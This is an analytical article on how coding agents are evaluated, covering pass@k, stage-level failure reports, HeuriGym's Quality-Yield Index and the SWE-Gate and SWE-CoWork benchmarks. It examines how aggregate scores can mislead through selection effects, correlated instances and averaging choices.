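# Stage-Level Failure Reports and Pass Rates in Evaluations of Coding Agents

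## What a pass rate records and what a stage report adds

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands, so that it can work through a programming task with little help from a person. Researchers and companies compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic way of checking the result. They usually publish the pass rate, which is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that pass the benchmark's final test. Some evaluations add a stage report, a table of how many attempts got through each part of the work and where the others stopped. A stage report can reveal differences between agents with the same pass rate. It can also mislead if the stage labels are unreliable or if a row of the table is based on only a few hard tasks.

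Coding-agent benchmarks still usually report a single figure. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1 publishes one aggregate score per system, and DeepSWE gives each attempt a binary reward.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of this testing follows the procedure in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which builds 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each task, a user had reported a bug or asked for a feature (the "issue"), and the project had accepted a developer's code change in response. *SWE-bench* splits that change into the edits to test files, which supply the tests, and the remaining edits, which are the reference patch. The reference patch is the human solution, and many papers call it the gold patch.

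They then ran the tests on the old code and again with the reference patch applied. Tests that switched from failing to passing are the fail-to-pass tests, which check that the issue is gone. Tests that passed both times are regression tests, which check that nothing else broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

The system under test gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it never sees either set of tests. An average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch edits 33 of those lines. When the system submits its patch, the grading program restores a clean copy of the repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs all the tests. A patch scores zero if it still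 won't apply after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting. A test that is missing from the log counts as failed. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function also scores zero. The result also depends on the tests being fair, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a widely used subset of the benchmark partly because many of its tests reject correct fixes.

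Models in 2023 mostly wrote their patches in one go. Today's agents explore the repository first, which requires a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. A run is one attempt by one model in one harness at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

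### One attempt and several

Runs vary. The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a pass rate needs a statement of how many attempts lie behind it. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and compute

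$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k runs that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Pass@k is easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best one. A user has no such oracle, and benefits from five attempts only by recognising which one is right. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that engineers had screened. Devstral 2, run in a minimal harness, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2%, and a 49.1% probability of succeeding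 on all five attempts at a task. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers report pass@1 from a single run per task. Across their ten repeats, that figure varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points even though nothing had changed between runs.

### Two systems that both score 54%

A stage is a defined part of the work with its own pass condition. A stage's conditional pass rate is the share of runs that pass it among those that reach it. To see what these rates add, suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks, once each. Each program has to run, then give usable output, then pass the final test.

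| Stage | System A: tasks passing | System A: conditional pass rate | System B: tasks passing | System B: conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 90 | 90% | 60 | 60% |
| Output is usable | 72 | 80% | 57 | 95% |
| Final test passes | 54 | 75% | 54 | 95% |

Each conditional rate is a count divided by the count above it, and each system's rates multiply to 54%. A and B have the same pass rate, but their developers have different work to do. Most of A's failures happen after the program runs. B produces good programs when it gets them to run.

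If team A completely repaired its weakest stage, the final test, all 72 of its tasks with usable output would pass, a gain of 18. If team B completely repaired its weakest stage, getting programs to run, 40 more tasks would move on to the later stages. If all 40 then passed, B would reach 94 passes. If they passed at the same rate as the 60 tasks that already run, 36 would pass and B would reach 90.

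B may not be the much better investment it appears to be, because the 40 tasks are not a random sample. They are the tasks on which B could not get a program to run, and whatever caused that (an unfamiliar library, a long specification) may cause trouble at later stages too. B's gain would exceed A's maximum gain of 18 only if more than 45% of these tasks passed once their programs ran. The pass rate is 90% among the tasks B already gets running, but the table doesn't show whether the rate for these 40 would be closer to 45% or 90%.

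The same selection makes a direct comparison of the later rows misleading. A could match B exactly on the 60 tasks where B's program runs, with 57 usable outputs and 54 passes, and also get 30 harder tasks to run, with usable output on 15 and no passes. These results add up to the totals in the table. A's later stages would look clearly worse than B's, but only because A got further on the hard tasks. In that case, raising B's first rate to A's level might add no passes. A fair comparison of a later stage uses only the tasks on which both systems reached it.

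In experiments, helping a model with a weak stage has raised its pass rate, but most tasks still failed. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the reference patch edits, its pass rate rose from about 2% to 4.8%. Hiding everything in those files except the edited lines and their surroundings raised it to 5.9%. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for far stronger systems on harder work. Its agents had to implement written design proposals in software systems averaging 2.4 million lines. The best agent resolved 14% of the 100 tasks, and the paper traces the largest group of failures to agents not finding all the code that needed changing. When three agents were given a file tree derived from the reference patch and specifications of the interfaces to build, their pass rates rose by 16 to 22 points, but none exceeded 34%. Because the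 help included interface specifications, the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better searching.

### Where stage labels come from

Evidence about a stage comes from automatic checks, comparison with a reference, or a judge's reading of the trajectory. How much a reader can trust a row in a stage report depends heavily on which of these produced it.

Automatic checks execute something and record what happened. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of optimisation problems, checks whether a program executes, whether it produces output in the expected format within a time limit, and whether the output passes verification. SWE-bench had a small stage report of this kind from the start, because Jimenez and colleagues reported the share of patches that applied as well as the share of tasks resolved. Claude 2 had 43.07% of its patches apply and resolved 1.97% of tasks. SWE-Llama 13b, which Jimenez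 and colleagues trained, had 53.62% apply and resolved 0.70%. SWE-Llama 13b therefore wrote well-formed patches more often but fixed fewer issues. Of its patches that applied, 1.3% resolved the issue, compared with 4.6% for Claude 2.

Test results can distinguish kinds of failure that a binary score combines. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's applied patches and found 907 that passed no fail-to-pass test and 26 that passed all of them but broke something else. Anyone can repeat checks like these, but they need something to execute, and no command tests whether an agent understood the request.

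Comparing an agent's work with a reference patch makes it possible to evaluate earlier parts of that work. TRAJEVAL, the method in *Coherence Collapse* (2026), compares the files and functions that the agent handled at each stage with those that the reference patch modifies. Recall is the share of the reference locations that the agent reached, and precision is the share of the agent's locations that belong to the reference. The calculation is mechanical, but it assumes that the human developers changed the right places and that no other places would do. A correct fix that takes a different approach can therefore score poorly.

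A judge can label almost anything by reading the trajectory and forming an opinion. The judge is now often a language model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prompts the judge to assign each unresolved run to its earliest failed stage: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch or verifying it. This flexibility makes the labels somewhat less reliable. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) based their main claims on fixed rules instead of model-written tags, because the tags may change with the labelling model or its prompt. Some studies combine methods. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) judge trajectories against validated requirements and plans, and find that popular agents fail in different places.

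Trajectories also show differences between successful runs. In one task that Shu and colleagues describe, Claude Code reached a working fix in 10 steps without a failed action, while another agent, OpenCode, took 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. Both runs count as resolved. Shu and colleagues offer their tool as a diagnostic and say that it does not replace the pass rate.

### The case for one number, and against it

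Evaluators have good reason to keep the pass rate. Anyone with the patches and the test environment can check it. The benchmark's makers set the tests before an agent attempts the task, so nobody can change the definition of success after seeing the results, and the scores of two systems can be compared if both face the same tests under the same conditions. Passing tests is also close to what users want, which is working code. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to textual similarity partly because developers judge code by tests, and partly because wrong programs in their data often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

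Grading the result also leaves agents free to choose their approach. Anthropic found that checking for a set sequence of steps makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks.

Diagnostics also give an author more numbers to choose from. In the LoLBench results, the model Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness resolved 14% of tasks, completed 26.3% of the proposals' sections and passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests. The ranking of systems can also depend on the measure. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 3 tasks and GLM-5.2 resolved 1, but GLM-5.2 passed more of the fail-to-pass tests, 32.0% against 28.6%. Peng and colleagues report all of these measures, but a vendor could report only one. *GardenBench* (2026)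 reports that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. This applies to pass rates as well, since a provider can choose the benchmark, the harness and the value of k.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly recommends justifying each metric, reporting established metrics whenever possible, and adding others beside them. For a stage report, that would mean naming the stages and their conditions before the runs and publishing every row afterward.

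*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, June 2026) makes the most direct case against relying on the single score. It argues that an end-to-end run can take hours, yet shows only that something failed, without showing what to fix. A team that wants to improve its agent then has to remove or swap parts one at a time and rerun the benchmark after each change. The paper compares this with ordinary software testing, where developers use integration tests to check the whole program and unit tests to check the pieces, and keep both. All the authors work for Tessl, which sells tooling for coding agents, and they draw on a harness they built themselves, so they have a commercial interest in the harness getting more attention.

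Some of the paper's evidence does not depend on that interest. The entries it collects from the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. Its answer to the objection that decomposed evaluation costs too much is weaker, because it claims that misdirected effort costs more but gives no figures. The paper accepts that end-to-end scores reflect real use and asks for component measurements alongside them, so its position is closer to that of the pass rate's defenders than its tone suggests. Anthropic's guide warns against grading the path but also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components.

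A stage report would meet only part of their demand, though, because the components they have in mind are parts of the system, such as the model, the context it receives, its tools and its checks, while a stage is a part of the work. If 40 of system B's programs do not run, the table shows the stage at which they failed but not the cause. The model may have written bad code, the harness may have cut off its context, or the test machine may lack a library. Telling these causes apart takes an experiment that varies one of them and holds the others fixed.

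## How HeuriGym separates running, valid and good solutions

*HeuriGym* (June 2025) runs automatic checks that produce a stage report with three rows, then scores the valid solutions for quality. Its nine tasks are combinatorial optimisation problems, in which a program has to find the best arrangement among a huge number that obey a set of rules. They include scheduling crews to cover an airline's flights and planning pickups and deliveries within time windows, as well as problems from chip design, compilers and biology. Each problem has 14 to 31 instances (particular inputs, such as one timetable), 218 in total. Every valid arrangement has a numerical score, so quality is much easier to measure than for ordinary software changes.

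The model gets a written problem description and an empty function, and writes the whole program. The harness runs this program on about five small demonstration instances and adds the error messages, verdicts and objective values to the prompt. The model then writes a new version, for up to ten rounds. On six of the nine problems, the program has 10 seconds to finish.

Stage I is execution, which includes loading libraries and reading and writing files. Stage II is usable output within the time limit, and stage III is a valid solution, one that satisfies every constraint. For N instances, the share that pass stage s within i rounds is

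$$\text{SOLVE}_s@i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{instance } n \text{ passes stage } s \text{ in one of the first } i \text{ rounds})$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This measure is cumulative. If the program from round 3 solves an instance and the program from round 4 breaks it again, the instance still counts, so the rate can never fall as i grows. It can also combine successes from different programs. GPT-o4-mini-high found a valid solution for 74.8% of instances at some point in its ten rounds, but its best single program for each problem covered only 69.3%.

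### Where the instances drop out

Multiplying the published rates after ten rounds by 218 gives the number of instances that each model lost at each stage.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I: program executes | 218 (100%) | 218 (100%) | 218 (100%) | 218 (100%) |
| Stage II: usable output | 213 (97.7%) | 192 (88.1%) | 195 (89.4%) | 218 (100%) |
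| Stage III: valid solution | 131 (60.1%) | 160 (73.4%) | 142 (65.1%) | 163 (74.8%) |
| Lost at stage II | 5 | 26 | 23 | 0 |
| Lost at stage III | 82 | 32 | 53 | 55 |
| Conditional pass rate, stage III | 61.5% | 83.3% | 72.8% | 74.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always produced output, but in 82 of its 87 failures the solution broke a constraint. This suggests improving how it handles constraints, for example by having it write and run its own checker. DeepSeek-R1 failed almost as many instances at the output stage as at verification. Its constraint handling looks comparatively good, and making its programs faster or its output better formatted seems as useful as improving that handling.

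The per-problem results support the advice for Claude but not the advice for DeepSeek-R1.

| Problem (instances) | Claude: no usable output | Claude: invalid | DeepSeek-R1: no usable output | DeepSeek-R1: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global routing (24) | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Pickup and delivery (30) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| E-graph extraction (23) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Protein sequence design (24) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
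| Intra-operator parallelism (28) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Technology mapping (31) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other three problems (58) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of DeepSeek-R1's 26 failures at the output stage, 24 come from global routing, the problem of planning wire paths across a chip. Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o4-mini-high produced usable output for every global routing instance, but none of it was valid. If DeepSeek-R1 had also produced usable output for those 24 instances, they would probably have failed the validity check instead. Without global routing, DeepSeek-R1 no longer looks weak at the output stage, passing 99.0% of instances compared with Claude's 97.4%.

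Pickup and delivery is a better target for DeepSeek-R1. It accounts for 25 of the model's 32 invalid solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found valid solutions for 29 of the 30 instances under the same time limit. For Claude, constraint handling remains the right target. Of its 82 invalid solutions, 54 are in pickup and delivery, e-graph extraction and protein design, and for each of these problems, some other model solved nearly every instance.

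Even a row for a single problem may not show why a program failed, because stage II failures include both slow programs and badly formatted output. In one *HeuriGym* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a solution in C++, which runs much faster than the usual Python. The problem was technology mapping, which asks for a circuit built from as few small lookup tables as possible. The first C++ program solved 24 of the 31 instances, while the first Python program solved none. The paper attributes the difference to timeouts. But its stage table shows the first Python program failing all 31 instances at stage I, so the program crashed before speed mattered, unless the harness logged timeouts as execution failures. After ten rounds, the Python version solved 23 instances, one fewer than the C++ program, and its solutions were of much higher quality (0.64 against 0.35).

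### One index for yield and quality

Yield is the share of instances for which a program produces a valid solution. Quality compares the cost of each valid solution, $c_n$, with the cost of an expert's solution, $e_n$. If $v$ of the N instances have a valid solution, then quality Q, yield Y and the index that combines them are

$$Q = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{n\ \text{valid}}\min\left(1, \frac{e_n}{c_n}\right), \qquad Y = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{QYI} = \frac{2QY}{Q+Y}$$

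QYI, the Quality-Yield Index, is the harmonic mean of quality and yield. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number, so high quality cannot make up for a very low yield. The benchmark calculates the index for each problem from the model's best round, then averages the nine results, weighted by number of instances.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the index, with 0.617 against 0.609 for GPT-o4-mini-high. GPT-o4-mini-high found valid solutions more often (74.8% against 65.1%), but Gemini's valid solutions were slightly better, with an average quality of 0.67 against 0.64.

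That lead is too small to mean much. In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the same feedback loop with four other models and reported spreads of 0.05 to 0.13 around the mean index. The two leaders also ran at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. GPT-o4-mini-high only runs at temperature 1, while Gemini's 0.617 comes from temperature 0. At temperature 1, Gemini scored 0.492.

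*HeuriGym* also takes the 0.62 to mean that Gemini's solutions are on average about 60% as effective as an expert's. The index can't show this, because a program with quality 0.9 and yield 0.47 has an index of 0.62, and so does a program with 0.62 on both. If quality is the same on every instance, the first program's objective values are about 11% worse than the expert's, but it fails on more than half of the instances. The second's are about 61% worse, and it fails on 38%. Someone who can fall back on an existing solver would probably prefer the first program, while someone who needs an answer as often as possible would prefer the second.

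Gemini's 0.62 includes zeros for 38 of the 218 instances, because the model found no valid solution for global routing or airline crew pairing. Its average index on the other seven problems must therefore be about 0.75. No model solved any global routing instance, which limited every model's score to at most 0.89.

### What the cap and the temperature experiment hide

The formula caps each quality ratio at 1, so a solution that beats the expert counts the same as a tie. Suppose that on a minimization problem, a program's objective value is half the expert's on one instance and double the expert's on another. Its average quality is 0.75 with the cap and 1.25 without it. The capped average doesn't show that the program beat the expert on the first instance, but removing the cap lets that win offset a much worse result on the second.

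*HeuriGym* reports the index with and without the cap. At temperature 0, no model gains more than 0.01 from removing the cap. At temperature 0.5, only LLaMA-4-Maverick gains much, rising from 0.305 to 0.365 and overtaking DeepSeek-V3, which stays at 0.332. It must have beaten the expert solution by a wide margin on at least one problem, which the capped index doesn't show. I still expect the capped index to be the safer headline figure, since a single weak expert solution can inflate an uncapped average.

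Only four of the eight models that ran at both temperature 0 and temperature 1 showed the trade-off that the temperature experiment is supposed to demonstrate, in which more randomness gives better solutions but fewer valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the four. Its yield fell from 0.66 to 0.48 at the higher temperature, while its quality rose from 0.53 to 0.77. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on both measures, and Qwen3-235B improved on both.

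Even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rise in quality doesn't establish that any solution improved. Quality is an average over valid solutions only, and Flash had about 40 fewer of them at temperature 1. For example, a program with quality 0.9 on five easy instances and 0.5 on five hard ones has an average of 0.7. If a new version fails on all the hard instances and does the same on the easy ones, its average rises to 0.9 although no solution improved. Cao and colleagues note the same limitation in their own comparisons. A fair test would compare quality only on the instances the model solved at both temperatures.

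A trade-off between yield and quality can arise within a program. On technology mapping, GPT-o4-mini-high's first program examined every way of dividing the circuit into pieces. It produced good solutions but ran out of time on large circuits, solving only 14 of 31 instances. By the fifth round, the program examined many options for small circuits and fewer for large ones, and it found valid solutions for all 31 instances. So feedback can reduce the trade-off, at least on this problem.

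### Instances that share one program

In each round, the model writes one program per problem, and that program handles all of the problem's instances. A model's final yield over the 218 instances therefore comes from nine programs. For example, one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs for operator scheduling tried to import a library that the test machine didn't have, an error that fails all 24 of that problem's instances.

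In 48 of the 81 combinations of nine models and nine problems, the model ended up with valid solutions for either all of the instances or none. Difficulty explains some of this, since no model produced a valid solution for global routing. But on airline crew pairing, five models had valid solutions for all 14 instances and two had none, which suggests that a program often works on every instance or on none.

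Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 69,890 failure records, which they collected from five methods on nine problems, six of them from *HeuriGym*. In 95.6% of the records, another instance in the same evaluation had failed in the same way. Some of these matches may have different causes, because only 53 error types cover all the failures. Still, a second failure of the same type from the same program adds little information, so the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would be equally informative) must be well below 218.

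This affects comparisons between models. GPT-o4-mini-high solved 21 more instances than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 14 of those are the crew pairing instances, on which Gemini never produced usable output, so a better program for that one problem would have removed two-thirds of the gap.

The 218 instances also seem to include the demonstration instances, on which the models received feedback. Cao and colleagues took six problems from the benchmark and list 28 demonstration and 105 held-out instances for them. For each problem, the two numbers add up to the original count. If so, about a fifth of the instances in those problems measure how well a model repairs known failures, not how well its program handles new inputs.

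The danger is greatest when a conclusion comes from a single problem. *HeuriGym* tested whether demonstrations and feedback help by varying both for Gemini 2.5 Pro on pickup and delivery, one of the benchmark's hardest problems. An appendix gives results for the same settings on the whole benchmark.

| Setting | Index on pickup and delivery | Index on all nine problems |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, 10 feedback rounds | 0.235 | 0.600 |
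| About half of the demonstrations, 10 rounds | 0.283 | 0.536 |
| All demonstrations, 10 rounds | 0.420 | 0.617 |
| All demonstrations, 5 rounds | 0.333 | 0.626 |
| All demonstrations, 1 round | 0.235 | 0.625 |

On the pickup and delivery problem, going from one feedback round to ten nearly doubles the index, and so does adding the demonstrations. On the whole benchmark, the demonstrations raise the index by less than 0.02, and ten rounds score slightly lower than one. The paper's main text concludes from pickup and delivery alone that demonstrations significantly boost performance and that repeated feedback is valuable. That problem has 30 instances, but each setting contributes only one final program, so each comparison is between two programs. In the main experiment, Gemini had solved 4 of the 30 instances after one round and 9 after ten.

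The figures for one feedback round are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the main results, Gemini had valid solutions for only 20% of all instances after its first round, but here the yield for "one round" is 62%. The *HeuriGym* code has a setting for how many earlier rounds stay in the prompt, so this row may describe runs where the prompt kept one earlier round, rather than runs that had only one round. If so, the last two rows of the whole-benchmark column provide little evidence about whether repeated feedback helps.

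### Later runs and newer benchmarks

These scores are all from models of late 2024 to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The project updated the *HeuriGym* leaderboard in February 2026, and it now covers 21 models. The 12 newer models had only five rounds, so a fair comparison uses the older models' five-round results. Using those results changes the order even among the older models. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-o4-mini-high by 72.9% to 69.7% after five rounds but trails it after ten.

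The leaderboard also calculates quality from the overall index and overall yield, treating the index as the harmonic mean of overall quality and overall yield. But the index is an average of nine harmonic means, which is generally lower. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this calculation gives a quality of 0.59, compared with 0.67 in the paper.

The choice of problems can affect the score even more than the formula does. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 in the original experiment and 0.63 when Cao and colleagues ran the same loop. They had left out global routing, technology mapping, and pickup and delivery, on which DeepSeek-V3 had originally found no valid solutions. They replaced these with three textbook problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which the benchmark's designers had excluded because models have probably memorised solutions to it. Most of the rise probably comes from this substitution.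 *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) also uses the index as its main metric, but on only four of the nine problems.

Cao and colleagues found that models in the feedback loop often broke working code while trying to improve it, a problem the cumulative stage rates do not show. Among runs whose program solved every demonstration instance at some point, only 40% still solved them all in every later round. Their method, DiSH, shows the model one example of each type of failure and allows only smaller edits as more instances pass. It raised the average index from 0.67 to between 0.78 and 0.80. For these models, limiting the edits helped more than selecting which failures to show. The first change alone raised the index to 0.76, and the second alone raised it to 0.69.

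*FrontierOR* (2026) applies similar stages to newer models and many more problems. It has 180 tasks from published operations research papers, each with five large instances. It first reports the share of programs that execute. It then reports the share of large instances where the program finds a valid solution, the share where that solution is also at most 1% worse than the commercial solver Gurobi's, and the share where the program also takes no longer than Gurobi. The last three rates are all calculated over the full 900 instances, so a model can't raise its quality figure by failing on hard instances. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, met all three conditions on 39% of instances when it had to write each program without feedback on solution quality, according to *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026).

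Wang and colleagues are organising a competition on these problems for January 2027 with another scoring rule. An invalid solution scores zero, a valid one scores its ratio to a reference solution, capped at 2, and every problem has equal weight. Equal weighting would have changed the 2025 results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by five percentage points in the share of instances solved. If each of the nine problems counted equally, both would be at 63%.

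The higher cap leaves room to reward solutions that beat the reference, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak references will inflate scores. This may explain an odd result in *FrontierOR*. Without feedback on solution quality, the best model succeeds on 39% of the full set but on 51% of a "Hard" subset of 50 tasks. The designers chose these tasks partly because Gurobi had hit its one-hour limit or taken unusually long. In such cases the reference is often just the best solution Gurobi had found when time ran out, and any program that finishes within the hour is at least as fast. The tasks that are hardest for the solver may therefore have the references that are easiest for the model to match.

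## What SWE-Gate and SWE-CoWork find after the tests pass

HeuriGym's Quality-Yield Index requires an objective-function value for every solution, and ordinary software changes don't have one. Two patches can fix the same bug and pass the same tests, yet one may break other people's programs. To measure that difference, an evaluator has to identify the project's other requirements and check whether each patch meets them.

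*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes these extra requirements from code review, in which a project's maintainers read a proposed change and ask for corrections before accepting it. In one example, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library that validates data, added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the output. The feature worked, but it changed a public format. A reviewer warned that this would be a breaking change and suggested a new parameter instead, and the contributor adopted the suggestion. Both versions would have passed a test of the feature alone. The paper calls such a request a review constraint, meaning a testable requirement that goes beyond fixing the reported problem.

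### From a review comment to a test

*SWE-Gate* builds its tasks from explicit requests that a language model extracts from review comments in established Python projects. It doesn't reuse the original code changes, partly because models may have memorised them. Instead, an agent looks for a place in another project where the same requirement would make sense and builds a new task there. The agent plants a bug, then writes a functional test that detects it, a constraint test, and two repairs. Both repairs fix the bug, but only one meets the constraint. The non-compliant repair shows that fixing the bug doesn't guarantee meeting the constraint, and the compliant one (the gold patch) shows that an agent can do both. After automatic checks and screening by a language model, He and colleagues inspected the remaining tasks by hand. The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 projects.

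One task uses pandas, a library for working with tables, whose `to_stata` method saves a table in the format of the statistics program Stata. A pandas function chooses a display format for each column, and its last branch raises an error for unsupported data types. The planted bug deletes that branch, so pandas silently accepts those types. The issue requires an explicit error, and the constraint also requires the error message to name the unsupported type. The constraint test tries to save a column of complex numbers and checks that the error message contains "complex128", the name of their type.

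| Version of pandas | Response to a column of complex numbers | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Error | Passes | Not required |
| With the planted bug | No error | Fails | Not required |
| Non-compliant repair | Error that doesn't name the type | Passes | Fails |
| Gold patch | Error that names complex128 | Passes | Passes |

A vague error message might delay a user by a few minutes, while the change to Pydantic's format could have broken other programs. *SWE-Gate* counts both kinds of violation equally, and about half of its tasks involve constraints on errors. The pandas test is also stricter than the constraint printed in the paper, because it accepts only Python's `NotImplementedError`. A repair that raised a `TypeError` naming complex128 would fail.

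### Agents break constraints they have read

He and colleagues ran four models in one harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, with one run per task. In the main condition, the agent saw both the issue and the constraint. In the second, it saw only the issue, but the hidden tests were the same. The counts below for the second condition are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Constraint shown: bug fixed | Constraint shown: both tests passed | Constraint hidden: bug fixed | Constraint hidden: both tests passed |
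|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 229 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 212 | 115 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 217 | 110 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 48 | 10 |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 706 | 360 |

When the agents' instructions included the constraint, 221 (34%) of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated it. The share was 49% when the instructions omitted the constraint.

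Showing the constraint helped GPT-5.5 complete 35 more tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 10 more because it fixed 30 fewer bugs, even though the share of its working repairs that met the constraint rose from 51% to 64%. He and colleagues suggest the extra requirement may have made the repairs harder. With one run per task, the gain of 10 tasks could also be due to chance.

The constraint tests lowered every model's score but changed the ranking in only one case. When the constraint was hidden, GPT-5.4-mini fixed more bugs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but passed the functional and constraint tests together less often. GPT-5.5 came first on both measures in both conditions, so the functional tests alone would have been enough to pick the best of these four models, but they would have overstated its performance.

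Breaking the results down further can mislead, because some of the groups are small. On constraints about errors, GPT-4o-mini complied in 79% of its working repairs (11 of 14) and GPT-5.5 in 73% (83 of 114). GPT-4o-mini fixed so few bugs that its rate is weak evidence of how well it follows constraints, as He and colleagues warn.

### How 63% of the tests becomes 8% of the assignments

*SWE-Gate* gives the agent written requirements, whereas *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent gather them by asking simulated colleagues and reading workplace records, some of which conflict. Each of its 101 assignments, one per real software project, places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and starts it with a short handoff note. Hidden tests then check the code.

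The average reference solution for these assignments adds almost 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files, and the agent has eight hours, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, an article on the German site KIberblick. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

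An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If it has m independent parts and the agent gets each one right with probability p, the agent completes the assignment with probability $p^m$.

| Chance of getting one part right | 1 part | 3 parts | 6 parts | 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 79% | 79% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

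If each assignment has six independent parts and an agent gets each part right 63% of the time, it completes about 6% of its assignments, which is close to the actual results. The real assignments probably have many more than six tests, but tests of the same feature tend to pass or fail together, so they behave like fewer independent parts.

This simple model does not fit another of the paper's experiments. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, to 79%. If each assignment had six independent parts, GPT-6 Astra should have completed about 25 assignments at that rate, but it still completed 8. If every assignment has equal weight in the overall pass rate, the average for the 93 incomplete assignments rose from about 60% to about 77%.

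So most assignments must contain something that Astra gets wrong even with the full requirements. It might be a difficult piece of programming, or a test that checks for a detail missing from the requirements. Lei and colleagues' analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 offers some support for the first explanation. Cornelißen reports that of the failed tests they could match to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation although the agent knew the requirement. That analysis used GPT-6 Astra to classify the agents' behaviour, so some of the labels may be wrong.

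The experiment also shows how a developer relying on a stage report could work on the wrong stage. Opus directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. When the researchers removed the need for communication in Astra's runs, the number of completed assignments didn't change, so a developer who responded to Opus's figures by improving only communication might see no more assignments completed. Better communication would probably still help, but only once agents can also implement everything they have learned.

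### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Partial credit is more useful to a developer whose agent rarely completes an assignment. Nine of the eleven models in *SWE-CoWork* are almost indistinguishable by completed assignments. Among these nine, Seed Evolving passed 39% of the fail-to-pass tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

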